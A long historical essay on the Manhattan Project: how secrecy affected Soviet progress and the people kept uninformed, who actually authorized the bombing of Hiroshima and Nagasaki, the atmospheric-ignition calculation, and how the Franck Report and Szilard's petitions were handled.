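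How much stolen information helped the Soviets depends on what was holding them up. If it was physics, the information saved them a lot of time. But most of the labor in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets were short of ore, without which a bomb design was of little use. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under Groves had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and that this slowed the Soviets significantly. Kurchatov estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

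The spies' earlier, less famous reports may have been more useful for this reason. In 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. They had thought a reactor needed enriched uranium, which is extremely expensive to make, so this information changed which factories they had to build.

Ord, with developers of artificial intelligence in mind, argues that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would see its key ideas leak within about two months to two years, leaving rivals only just behind. He acknowledges the objection that the Soviets were unusual, since they had a large spy network and could recruit communists who wanted to help an ally, but he expects spying to go on working well. The evidence supports him on ideas, but it doesn't show that losing a lead in ideas means losing a lead in weapons. The American monopoly lasted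 four years even though the Soviets had the design from the start. It depended much more on factories and ore than on secrecy about physics.

Secrecy also misled the people who kept it. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. A month earlier Szilard, who had seen far less secret information, had given the House an estimate of six years. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates and were further off. Groves had information about uranium that others lacked, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying, which he knew more about than anyone. He also did not account for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else to the bomb. Because so much of the evidence was classified, few people could have told him where his reasoning was weak.

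### The case for the secrecy

Secrecy worked much better against Germany and Japan, its official targets. Project leaders found no evidence of Axis espionage during the war and traced no sabotage to enemy agents. Hiroshima came as a surprise. German physicists had shown in April 1942 that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach, but never used this to argue for a much larger program. Werner Heisenberg, a leading German physicist, realized after the war that they could have. News that the Americans were building whole towns to make a bomb would have been a far stronger argument than any laboratory result.

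It is hard to say how much of this was due to good security and how much to German inattention. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. They told alarmed officials that they had deduced what was going on, as any technical person might. German scientists could presumably have done the same. But a government deciding in 1942 how much to conceal couldn't count on its enemy being inattentive, and a wrong guess might have led to a German bomb.

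Groves's defenders can also say that critics judge the secrecy by the wrong standard. Better-informed generals, including Groves, never expected to keep the bomb from the Soviets forever. They wanted to make it slower and more expensive for another country to get one, and by that standard even a partly leaked secret is worth keeping.

Hiding the project from Congress helped the work move fast by avoiding a debate that might have taken months or ended the project. But inside the project, secrecy and speed conflicted, and Groves knew it. He wrote that finishing the bomb was the "overriding consideration" in every security decision, which is why Oppenheimer got his clearance.

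### People nobody told or asked

The Army removed farming families from the land that became Oak Ridge, many with only weeks to leave, and did the same at Hanford. Some of the Hanford removals ended up in court. The censors let newspapers in the region report this as long as they didn't reveal what the land was for, since complete silence would have drawn more attention. Governments at war often take land for bases, and they don't normally need the owners' consent. But these families, unlike most owners in that position, didn't know enough to argue that the project should go elsewhere.

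About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, and most never knew what they were making. Security officers had no facts to offer them, so they asked for silence on grounds of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Workers could quit, and a great many did because conditions were bad. But unlike Condon, who knew what the work was and so could weigh it and leave, they could not decide whether they were willing to help make such a weapon.

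People downwind of the Trinity test had no choice. Radioactive ash fell over a wide area of New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and nobody had warned the residents. The Army found a cover story for the explosion afterward and could have found one for moving people beforehand, though a warning would arguably have exposed the test. After Hiroshima, the bomb's existence was no longer a secret to protect.

Congress set up compensation for people harmed by nuclear testing in 1990, but it did not cover the victims of Trinity until July 2025, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). Rep. Gabe Vasquez's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Program (RECA) For New Mexico Downwinders* explains that the government pays $100,000 to people who have had a qualifying cancer and who lived, worked or went to school in New Mexico for at least a year between September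 24, 1944, and November 6, 1962, or for the whole period from June 30 to July 31, 1962. Relatives can claim for someone who has died, and the deadline is December 31, 2027. A payment is not a finding that Trinity caused the illness, since someone who moved to the state in 1955, ten years after the test, can qualify.

The law also covers people who lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky, according to a health clinic's guide, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties said they would seek to add more communities, Lohmann (2026) reported. Tina Cordova, who founded a group for the New Mexico downwinders, expects that tens of thousands of people in the state could qualify. She told the Albuquerque Journal that there was no way to find the number, "because our government has never,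 ever assessed the damage" (*As Trinity test anniversary looms, downwinders grateful for big political win*).

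## Who decided to use the bomb, and what did they know?

Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Groves went in by a back door to avoid reporters, as Burr (2005) recounts in the annotated document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Groves's memo for the meeting, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945), covered topics from isotope separation to uranium from the Belgian Congo. Stimson brought three pages on what the bomb would mean for the world. He wrote that within four months the United States would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", and that one such bomb could destroy a whole city.

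The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained about having to read papers, according to notes Wellerstein published with documents from his Truman book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

In his memo, Groves expected the first uranium bomb around August 1 and added, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." That made the matter sound more settled than it had been under Roosevelt. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed only that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese, and Groves later recalled Roosevelt asking that December about using it on Germany. But Roosevelt had never told Truman about the project, so Truman relied on his briefers to know what Roosevelt had wanted. There is no sign that anyone at the meeting asked Truman whether to use the bomb.

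### How cities became the target

At first, officials in Washington talked about using the bomb on a military target. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* traces the assumption that it would hit a city to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. Engineers there were designing a weapon to do its damage by blast, which works best on light buildings like those in Japanese cities. Malloy's *Four Days in May* (2009) reports that by December 1944 the only question for William Parsons, who ran the laboratory's ordnance division, was which city to destroy first.

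In April 1945 a Target Committee of air force officers and project scientists began considering targets. At its meeting in Oppenheimer's office on May 10 and 11, it looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that blast could damage and American bombers were unlikely to hit before August. Kyoto, a city of a million people, was first on its list. Because it was an intellectual center, its people would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon", according to the minutes of the Target Committee (1945). Hiroshima had an army depot and nearby hills that might focus the blast. The members agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted. They also discussed bombing the emperor's palace, but left that decision to the authorities on military policy.

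On May 28 the committee decided to aim for the center of the chosen city and ignore its industrial areas, which were small and mostly on the outskirts. Marshall had not seen this decision when he told Stimson the next day that the bomb might first hit a purely military target, such as a large naval base. If that failed, he suggested attacking manufacturing areas after warning people to leave.

Stimson asked Groves for the committee's report on May 30. Groves tried to delay, saying he wanted to discuss it with Marshall first. By Groves's account, Stimson answered, "On this matter I am the kingpin," and made him send for it. Stimson had visited Kyoto in the 1920s and refused to let the air force destroy it.

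### What the Interim Committee took for granted

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May, with Truman's approval, and chaired it. His assistant George Harrison, the president of an insurance company, took the chair when he was away. James Byrnes, a former senator who held no office at the time, sat as Truman's personal representative. The other members were Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy; William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state; Vannevar Bush; James Conant; and Karl Compton, the president of MIT. Four physicists advised them as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton.

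Five of the Interim Committee's eight members already helped run the project or other wartime research. None was a sitting member of Congress, and nobody at the meetings was an expert on Japan. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan."

The committee's official task was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to make recommendations on postwar research, controls and legislation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). That wording does not mention using the bomb. Groves said the committee existed less to give advice than to assure the public and foreign leaders that the War Department had not made the decisions alone. He may have been playing down a body that interfered with his plans, but his description fits what happened on the question of whether to use the bomb.

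The committee spent most of the morning of May 31 on postwar questions, including what to tell the Soviet Union. Over lunch the members talked about demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese without attacking anyone. Oppenheimer and Groves opposed this. The group worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would spoil the shock, according to OSTI. (The Met Lab's written case for a demonstration, the Franck Report, came in June.)

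In the afternoon Stimson summed up. The United States would give no warning and could not concentrate on a civilian area, but it should make "a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible". Conant suggested meeting both aims by bombing a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb on such a target as soon as possible and without warning. Bard changed his mind and on June 27 proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning.

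Arthur Compton remembered that using the bomb had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. Malloy finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use it, though officials did argue about where, when and how.

Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to ignore factories, but Malloy thinks Groves let Stimson and Conant keep believing that the bomb would hit one. At Hiroshima the bomber's crew aimed at a bridge in the city center. Bombing a plant surrounded by workers' houses would also have killed the workers' families, which limits how much Groves's silence mattered. Stimson didn't need Groves to tell him that, and Malloy suspects that Stimson was partly deceiving himself.

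### How Britain gave its consent

The Quebec Agreement gave Churchill a veto over the bomb's use, so Truman needed British consent to bomb Japan, although he did not need a vote in Congress. The agreement also barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against each other, and from sharing information about it with other countries unless both approved. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian officials oversaw the arrangement.

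At the Pentagon on July 4, 1945, twelve days before the first bomb test, Britain consented to using the bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that his government agreed, and that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with Truman at their coming meeting in Germany. The committee's minutes (1945) record the agreement of both governments without naming a city or setting conditions. British officials hesitated more over publishing the Smyth Report than over using the bomb. Churchill later wrote that whether to use it had never been an issue.

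On June 21, the Interim Committee had already recommended dropping the consent requirement, but the minutes of July 4 are a clearer record of official approval than anything Truman signed.

### The order to the air force

Top air force commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city, so they asked Marshall for written authorization. Marshall was at Potsdam, Germany, where Truman was meeting Stalin and Churchill. Groves drafted the order in Washington, Marshall and Stimson approved it, and General Thomas Handy, the acting chief of staff, issued it on July 25.

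Under this order, the air force could drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3. It could drop more bombs on those targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Nobody in Washington had to approve the attack on Nagasaki separately. The crew carrying the second bomb bombed Nagasaki after bad weather and other problems kept them from bombing Kokura.

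Truman signed no order to use the bomb. His July 31 note with the words "Release when ready" was about a press statement, though people sometimes cite it as such an order. In an interview around 1963, Groves said that writers who expected to find a formal presidential order didn't understand how the project worked.

### The standard account

The best-known explanation is still Stimson's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), which he wrote for *Harper's* after critics had begun to question the bombings. American forces were due to invade the southern island of Kyushu on November 1, 1945, and the main island of Honshu the next spring. Stimson expected the fighting to last until late 1946 at the earliest, and had heard that it might cause more than a million American casualties, including the wounded. He thought that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his advisers surrender,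 so he called using the bomb "our least abhorrent choice".

Truman wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, that the final decision of where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". Morton's *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, a history published by the Army, says there was never any doubt that Truman made the decision.

A good deal of evidence supports the account. Truman heard the Interim Committee's recommendations from Stimson on June 6. On June 18 he reviewed the invasion plan with his military chiefs and heard a range of casualty estimates. He received a detailed report on the Trinity test on July 21 and a schedule for the bombs on July 24. Truman made some kind of decision when he let the attack go ahead knowing all this.

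But nobody has found a meeting at which Truman compared the bomb with the invasion and picked one. On June 18 he went ahead with the plan to invade Kyushu, and the minutes contain only a hint that the bomb was discussed. He and his advisers were preparing both to invade and to use the bomb. Historians also dispute Stimson's casualty figure. That June, an Army planner had derided an estimate of 500,000. Stimson wrote in the same article that he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest not using the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with an agonizing choice over using it.

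### Wellerstein's argument

Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and that his one major decision was to spare Kyoto, a choice he misunderstood.

In July, Groves still wanted Kyoto on the target list, and Stimson wanted Truman's support for keeping it off. Stimson and Truman discussed it again at Potsdam on July 24. The reasons Stimson recorded in his diary were mainly strategic. He feared that destroying Kyoto would embitter the Japanese and push them toward the Soviet Union. Truman wrote in his journal the next day that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He added, "The target will be a purely military one." Wellerstein concludes that Stimson had exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away thinking he had chosen a military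 base over a city. On this reading, Truman believed what he told the public on August 6, when he called Hiroshima a military base.

Wellerstein also points out that Stimson never mentions in his briefing notes telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians. Wellerstein adds that Truman saw a sample announcement of an attack on "Nagasaki Naval Base" and would not have realized that this meant a city, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*.

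Truman may not have known that a second bomb was coming so soon, either. The telegram Stimson showed him on July 24 listed one bomb "of tested type," meaning the plutonium design, as ready about August 6 and another about August 24. It did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which was due at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. A reader who missed the distinction would have expected one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks. The air force dropped the uranium bomb on August 6 and the plutonium bomb three days later.

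On August 10 Groves reported in a memo that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that the bomb was not to be used on Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Wellerstein interprets Truman's reaction as a sign that he had just found out what he had authorized.

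Reviewers have mostly been persuaded. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA official, finds the case strong and compares Truman's assent to the target list with the political scientist Warner Schilling's idea of deciding "without actually choosing". The historian Eric Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls the argument novel and compelling, and his reservations are about later chapters. Publishers Weekly is also favorable, but describes the book as "a remarkable act of reading between the lines", and much of it is indeed inference.

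Other historians have read the same journal differently. Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, have suggested that Truman either didn't understand the bomb's power or was deceiving himself about the targets. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real decision between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Malloy agrees that nobody debated whether to use the bomb, but thinks someone "almost certainly" discussed the July order with Truman. Wellerstein told Thomas that historians have often filled gaps in the record with whatever made sense in retrospect.

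It is also risky to assume that nothing was said where the record has gaps. No official record survives of what Truman and Churchill said at an hour-long meeting at Potsdam, where by Churchill's account Marshall was also present. Byrnes had attended the Interim Committee's discussion as Truman's representative and could have told him about the workers' houses at any time. Truman had also heard things that should have made him suspicious. In April Stimson told him in writing that one bomb could destroy a city. On June 6, as Malloy recounts, Stimson told Truman he was afraid that air raids would soon leave too little of Japan standing for the new bomb to have "a fair background to show its strength". A weapon meant for a naval base would not seem to need undamaged cities.

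None of this proves that Truman understood the plan. He could have known what the bomb could do to a city and still thought it would hit a military base. At the June 6 meeting, Stimson also said he wanted to hold the air force to precision bombing, so Truman was getting conflicting messages. The evidence that nobody asked him to choose between the bomb and an invasion is much stronger than the evidence about what kind of target he thought Hiroshima was.

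If Wellerstein is right about that too, the bombing had weaker authorization than the standard account implies, because Truman, the person entitled to approve it, thought he was approving something else. If Wellerstein is wrong, Truman knowingly let the plan go ahead, but his subordinates had written it before he saw any of it.

### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

Project scientists had faced a smaller version of this problem in 1942, when they considered a possible danger to everyone on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley that July, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer, who was running the meeting, took the question seriously enough to consult Arthur Compton.

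Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, quickly worked out that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Very hot air loses energy fast, because its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in full in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after the bombs had gone off. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses, they found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

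The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was higher than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Bethe denied this in 1976, saying there had never been any such probability and the reaction was impossible. Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley, remembered the question being open for only a few hours.

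Bethe is more believable on what the physicists calculated. Comparing energy gains with losses gives a ratio, which can't be converted into odds of three in a million. Any probability would have had to reflect the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which was small but not zero. In 1954 weapon designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

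If Compton did have such a limit in mind, though, it meant accepting a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the world's roughly 2.3 billion people. That is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Some people would accept that risk to beat Hitler to the bomb and others would accept none, a disagreement that physics can't settle. Serber recalled that the question reached Washington in a document and kept coming back down to the scientists, so officials had some idea of it. But there is no sign that anyone asked Congress, or any other country, how much risk was acceptable.

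The physicists were right, and a public debate would probably have frightened people needlessly. They were also the only people who could do the calculation. The arrangement was weak because no independent group had the job of checking their work, and nobody outside the project could have stopped a test if the answer had been less reassuring.

### What remained for Truman to decide

Truman had the formal power to stop the bomb at any point after he became president on April 12, 1945. By then engineers at Los Alamos had designed it for use on cities, and the government had spent most of the $2 billion. The air force had trained a special unit and chosen its Pacific base. Truman could still have chosen to bomb a naval base, issue a warning or delay, but he would have had to raise these options himself or hear them from advisers who had mostly ruled them out. Groves's biographer Robert Norris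 describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans".

The plans could be changed, however. Stimson got Kyoto off the target list even though it was the Target Committee's first choice and Groves kept arguing for it. On August 10 Truman stopped the atomic bombing with a single instruction.

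## What did the project's scientists ask for, and who heard them?

Scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago had solved their hardest problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the weapon, so they had time to think about what would happen afterward. Over the next year they wrote two reports, signed petitions and voted in a poll. Some of these reached the War Department, but there is no sign that any reached Truman.

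### Early warnings

In 1944 Compton had a committee study the future of "nucleonics", the scientists' word for the field of atomic energy. Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist, chaired it, and Fermi and Franck were members. Compton received the committee's *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, usually called the Jeffries Report, that November. The report dealt with the postwar world rather than the war with Japan, and much of it urged generous support for peacetime research so that the United States would stay ahead. But the committee also warned that staying ahead wouldn't make the country safe, and that controlling atomic weapons would take an international authority with police powers.

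Younger Chicago scientists were asking similar questions separately. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that security rules kept one of them, John Simpson, from learning that Franck and Szilard were already working on the subject. Army orders allowed the younger group to meet only in twos and threes, but they organized seminars anyway. By early 1945, according to an official U.S. Army history, small groups at the Met Lab were questioning whether to use the bomb at all. When Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson asked Groves that March whether anyone was flinching from using it, Groves answered that he had heard no such rumors.

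Szilard had changed his mind. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush to speed up the work, reasoning that the public would never grasp the power of atomic weapons, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used them in this war. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* contrasts this with the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in March 1945, on how vulnerable the United States would be to atomic attack. Szilard wrote that an enemy could attack without aircraft by smuggling bombs ashore in peacetime, trucking them into the cities and setting them off later. Einstein again wrote to Roosevelt for him, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when he died on April 12.

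Szilard then tried to see Truman but got an appointment instead with James Byrnes, Truman's choice for secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviets "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. Byrnes refused to show Truman the memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). A few days later Byrnes proposed that the Interim Committee recommend using the bomb, and the committee adopted that recommendation on June 1.

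### The Franck Report as an argument

On June 2 Compton told the Met Lab staff about the Interim Committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he told them the committee had already recommended an attack without warning, but Byers thinks he left this out. If Byers is right, the scientists believed they were writing about an open question.

Franck chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, dated June 11. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) conceded at the start that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy. They wrote because they belonged to a small group who knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

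The Franck Report started from the claim that the science could not stay secret. British scientists already knew the basic results, Soviet physicists had understood the main facts in 1940, and the project's own staff would scatter to universities after the war. Cornering the world's uranium would not help for long either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very likely had some.

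The committee therefore expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States showed that it had a bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The committee thought the United States would be in danger even if it had more bombs than anyone else, because its people and industry were concentrated in a few large cities. An attacker could hide bombs in all of these cities and set them off at once. Besides a treaty, the only defense the committee could think of was to spread the population and industry across the country.

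So everything depended on an international agreement, which would require trust. A country that secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would have trouble persuading others that it wanted to abolish it. Americans might also object to such an attack. The United States had large stocks of poison gas, but recent polls had shown that the public opposed using it even to shorten the war.

The committee's recommendation depended on how likely an agreement was. If there was a real chance of one, the United States should first set off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It could still bomb Japan later, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum. If there was little chance, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race early. It might be better to keep quiet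 for another five or six years while the country learned to make bomb fuel from the common forms of uranium and thorium.

The proposal to delay, which gets much less attention than the proposal to demonstrate the bomb, would have kept a secret program going for years into peacetime. The committee recognized some of the difficulties, noting that research might lose support if nobody could see a result, and that other countries might learn of the work anyway and trust the United States even less.

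Nearly all of these premises are strategic. Someone with no objection to killing civilians could accept everything the committee wrote about secrecy, arms races and the layout of American cities. Even when it raised horror at the "wholesale destruction of civilian life", it was mainly predicting how people would react, and it said its case for delay stood "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Its moral premises are mostly about who should speak and decide. It held that people who know of a danger to everyone have a duty to give warning, and that other nations should be able to share the responsibility for such a decision. Arguing from strategy made sense for readers in the War Department, but it gave readers who made different predictions little reason to agree.

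### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast of three or four years was very good, as the Soviet Union needed four, far fewer than Groves told the Senate to expect. The committee was partly lucky, because it based its forecast on what Soviet physicists could work out and did not know how much spies were giving them. Its estimate of eight or ten years for the Soviets to catch up was much too short by warhead count, since they did not do so until the late 1970s.

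The committee underestimated how powerful the bombs would be, probably because of compartmentalization. It thought that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT, but the Trinity test produced an explosion of that size five weeks later. Someone corrected the estimate before publication. The later version, which the Federation of American Scientists posts as *The "Franck Report"* (1945), says that bombs of that size may already exist "at present". It also omits a sentence expressing doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist.

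The committee was certain that the American public, once informed, would support all attempts to make the use of such weapons impossible. This was its weakest prediction. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings, though they might have answered differently if asked before the victory.

Americans never dispersed their cities on anything like the scale the committee had in mind, and no country has attacked an American city with an atomic bomb. Many strategists credit the fear of retaliation, to which the committee gave little weight. Still, eighty years without an attack doesn't prove the danger was small.

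Its prediction about trust is the hardest to test because international control failed but might have failed anyway. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, suspect that sparing Japan and offering international control might not have prevented the arms race because of Stalin's paranoia.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling that the scientists "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

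In a note attached to the report, Compton complained that the committee had not considered how many lives the bomb would probably save, or that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The first complaint was unfair, because the committee had mentioned saving American lives and argued that the harm done by using the bomb might outweigh that benefit. Szilard had made the second point to Bush in January 1944.

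The question went to the four physicists of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, who answered on June 16. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that some scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others thought immediate use would save American lives and improve the chances of preventing war. The four were closer to the second group, because they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand that the weapons might soon be ready, and asking for suggestions on how to cooperate.

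The four scientists also disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems. But whether a demonstration would end the war depended largely on Japanese politics, and whether an alternative is acceptable is partly a moral question. They gave no reason from physics for thinking a demonstration would fail.

The Panel was also judging a different proposal from Franck's. Yoshida and von Hippel point out that Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to prepare for arms control, while the Panel considered a demonstration as a way to make Japan surrender.

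The Panel may not have been unanimous, either. In an August 9 letter to Lawrence, the physicist Karl Darrow recalled him saying that he had favored a demonstration and had debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied on August 17, after Japan had surrendered, that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes.

Whether a demonstration could have worked is still uncertain. Yoshida and von Hippel consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which at about 15 kilometers across is wide enough to spare the shore. The light would have peaked after about a second and a half and fallen to a tenth of its peak within eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to see the explosion, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb over a forested mountain within 50 kilometers of Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees over an area three kilometers wide, which officials could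 have visited. They think such a demonstration might possibly have moved the government as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

Some scientists suggested inviting Japanese officials to watch a test. According to an account in University of Chicago Magazine, others objected that the negotiations would take so long that the war would end first. This is a strange objection to a proposal meant to save lives, unless they expected the war to end soon anyway.

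The Interim Committee accepted the Panel's conclusion on June 21, as OSTI notes. Six days later Ralph Bard broke with the rest of the committee. In *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (1945), he proposed giving Japan two or three days' warning, partly because of America's position as "a great humanitarian nation". He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet position, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Bard wrote that nobody could estimate the chances of success and that the only way to find out was to try.

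Unlike the Chicago scientists, Bard could get an appointment with Truman. He used it to argue that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary, and Truman replied that he had given the invasion careful attention. In her account of their talk, Alice Kimball Smith, a historian of the scientists' movement, does not mention a warning about the bomb.

### Szilard's petition

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it. In a July 3 draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" (Szilard, 1945). He said American bombers were already using methods in Japan that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed.

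He then rewrote the petition to attract more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated July 17, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard (1945) left out both of those passages. He now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The July 3 draft had already allowed for a possible exception if Japan rejected public terms, so the change was smaller than it looks. The new version attracted few additional signers. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, and many junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed.

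On July 26 the United States, Britain and China published terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. These events largely met Szilard's first condition, read literally, though nobody in Washington was acting on his petition. But the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor, so Szilard probably would not have thought the terms detailed enough.

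Wigner carried a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the Clinton Laboratories signed their own text. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and give Japan time to consider it, before using it without restriction. They did not mention surrender terms. Gest, one of the signers, later went through the files at the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted at least 67 names on the Oak Ridge text, 67 on the Chicago petition and 18 on another petition of July 13, or about 152 in all. Counts vary because people signed many separate copies. More people might have signed at Oak Ridge, but the Army stopped the petition from circulating there on the ground that it implied the bomb was nearly ready.

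Almost nobody at Los Alamos got the chance to sign Szilard's petition. Szilard had sent it to Edward Teller, who took it to Oppenheimer. A few weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb. Some accounts say Oppenheimer forbade the petition's circulation, but Gest concludes that he only talked Teller out of circulating it. Teller later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Teller said he was ashamed of having listened, although the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that the two had agreed at the time.

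Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos by then. A Polish physicist on the British team, he had joined out of fear of a German bomb and resigned late in 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on one. By his own later account, security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore couldn't prompt anyone else to reconsider. Byers calls him a notable exception among the Los Alamos staff. Richard Feynman, another physicist there, said near the end of his life that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

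### Why Truman did not see it

Groves disliked Szilard and was looking for something to use against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents his July 4 letter to Churchill's science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, asking about a meeting with Szilard. Groves hoped to learn whether Szilard had passed on secrets, but nothing came of it.

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19, in an envelope that he wanted no one to open except the person who opened the president's mail. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's district office, and Nichols sent it to Groves on July 25, the day the air force received its order to drop the bomb. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", partly because he thought this would help keep the scientists to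 approved channels. Groves's office delivered the petition to Stimson's on August 1.

Stimson's staff filed the petition instead. Gordon Arneson, an Army captain who kept the Interim Committee's records, explained why in a May 1946 memo. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country.

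The last reason is weak, since Truman, who was at Potsdam, had approved the press statement about the bomb only the day before the petition reached Stimson's office. Arneson was right that the decision had been made, but the petition had taken 13 days to get from Compton to Stimson's office. He also described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war, which left out Szilard's conditions.

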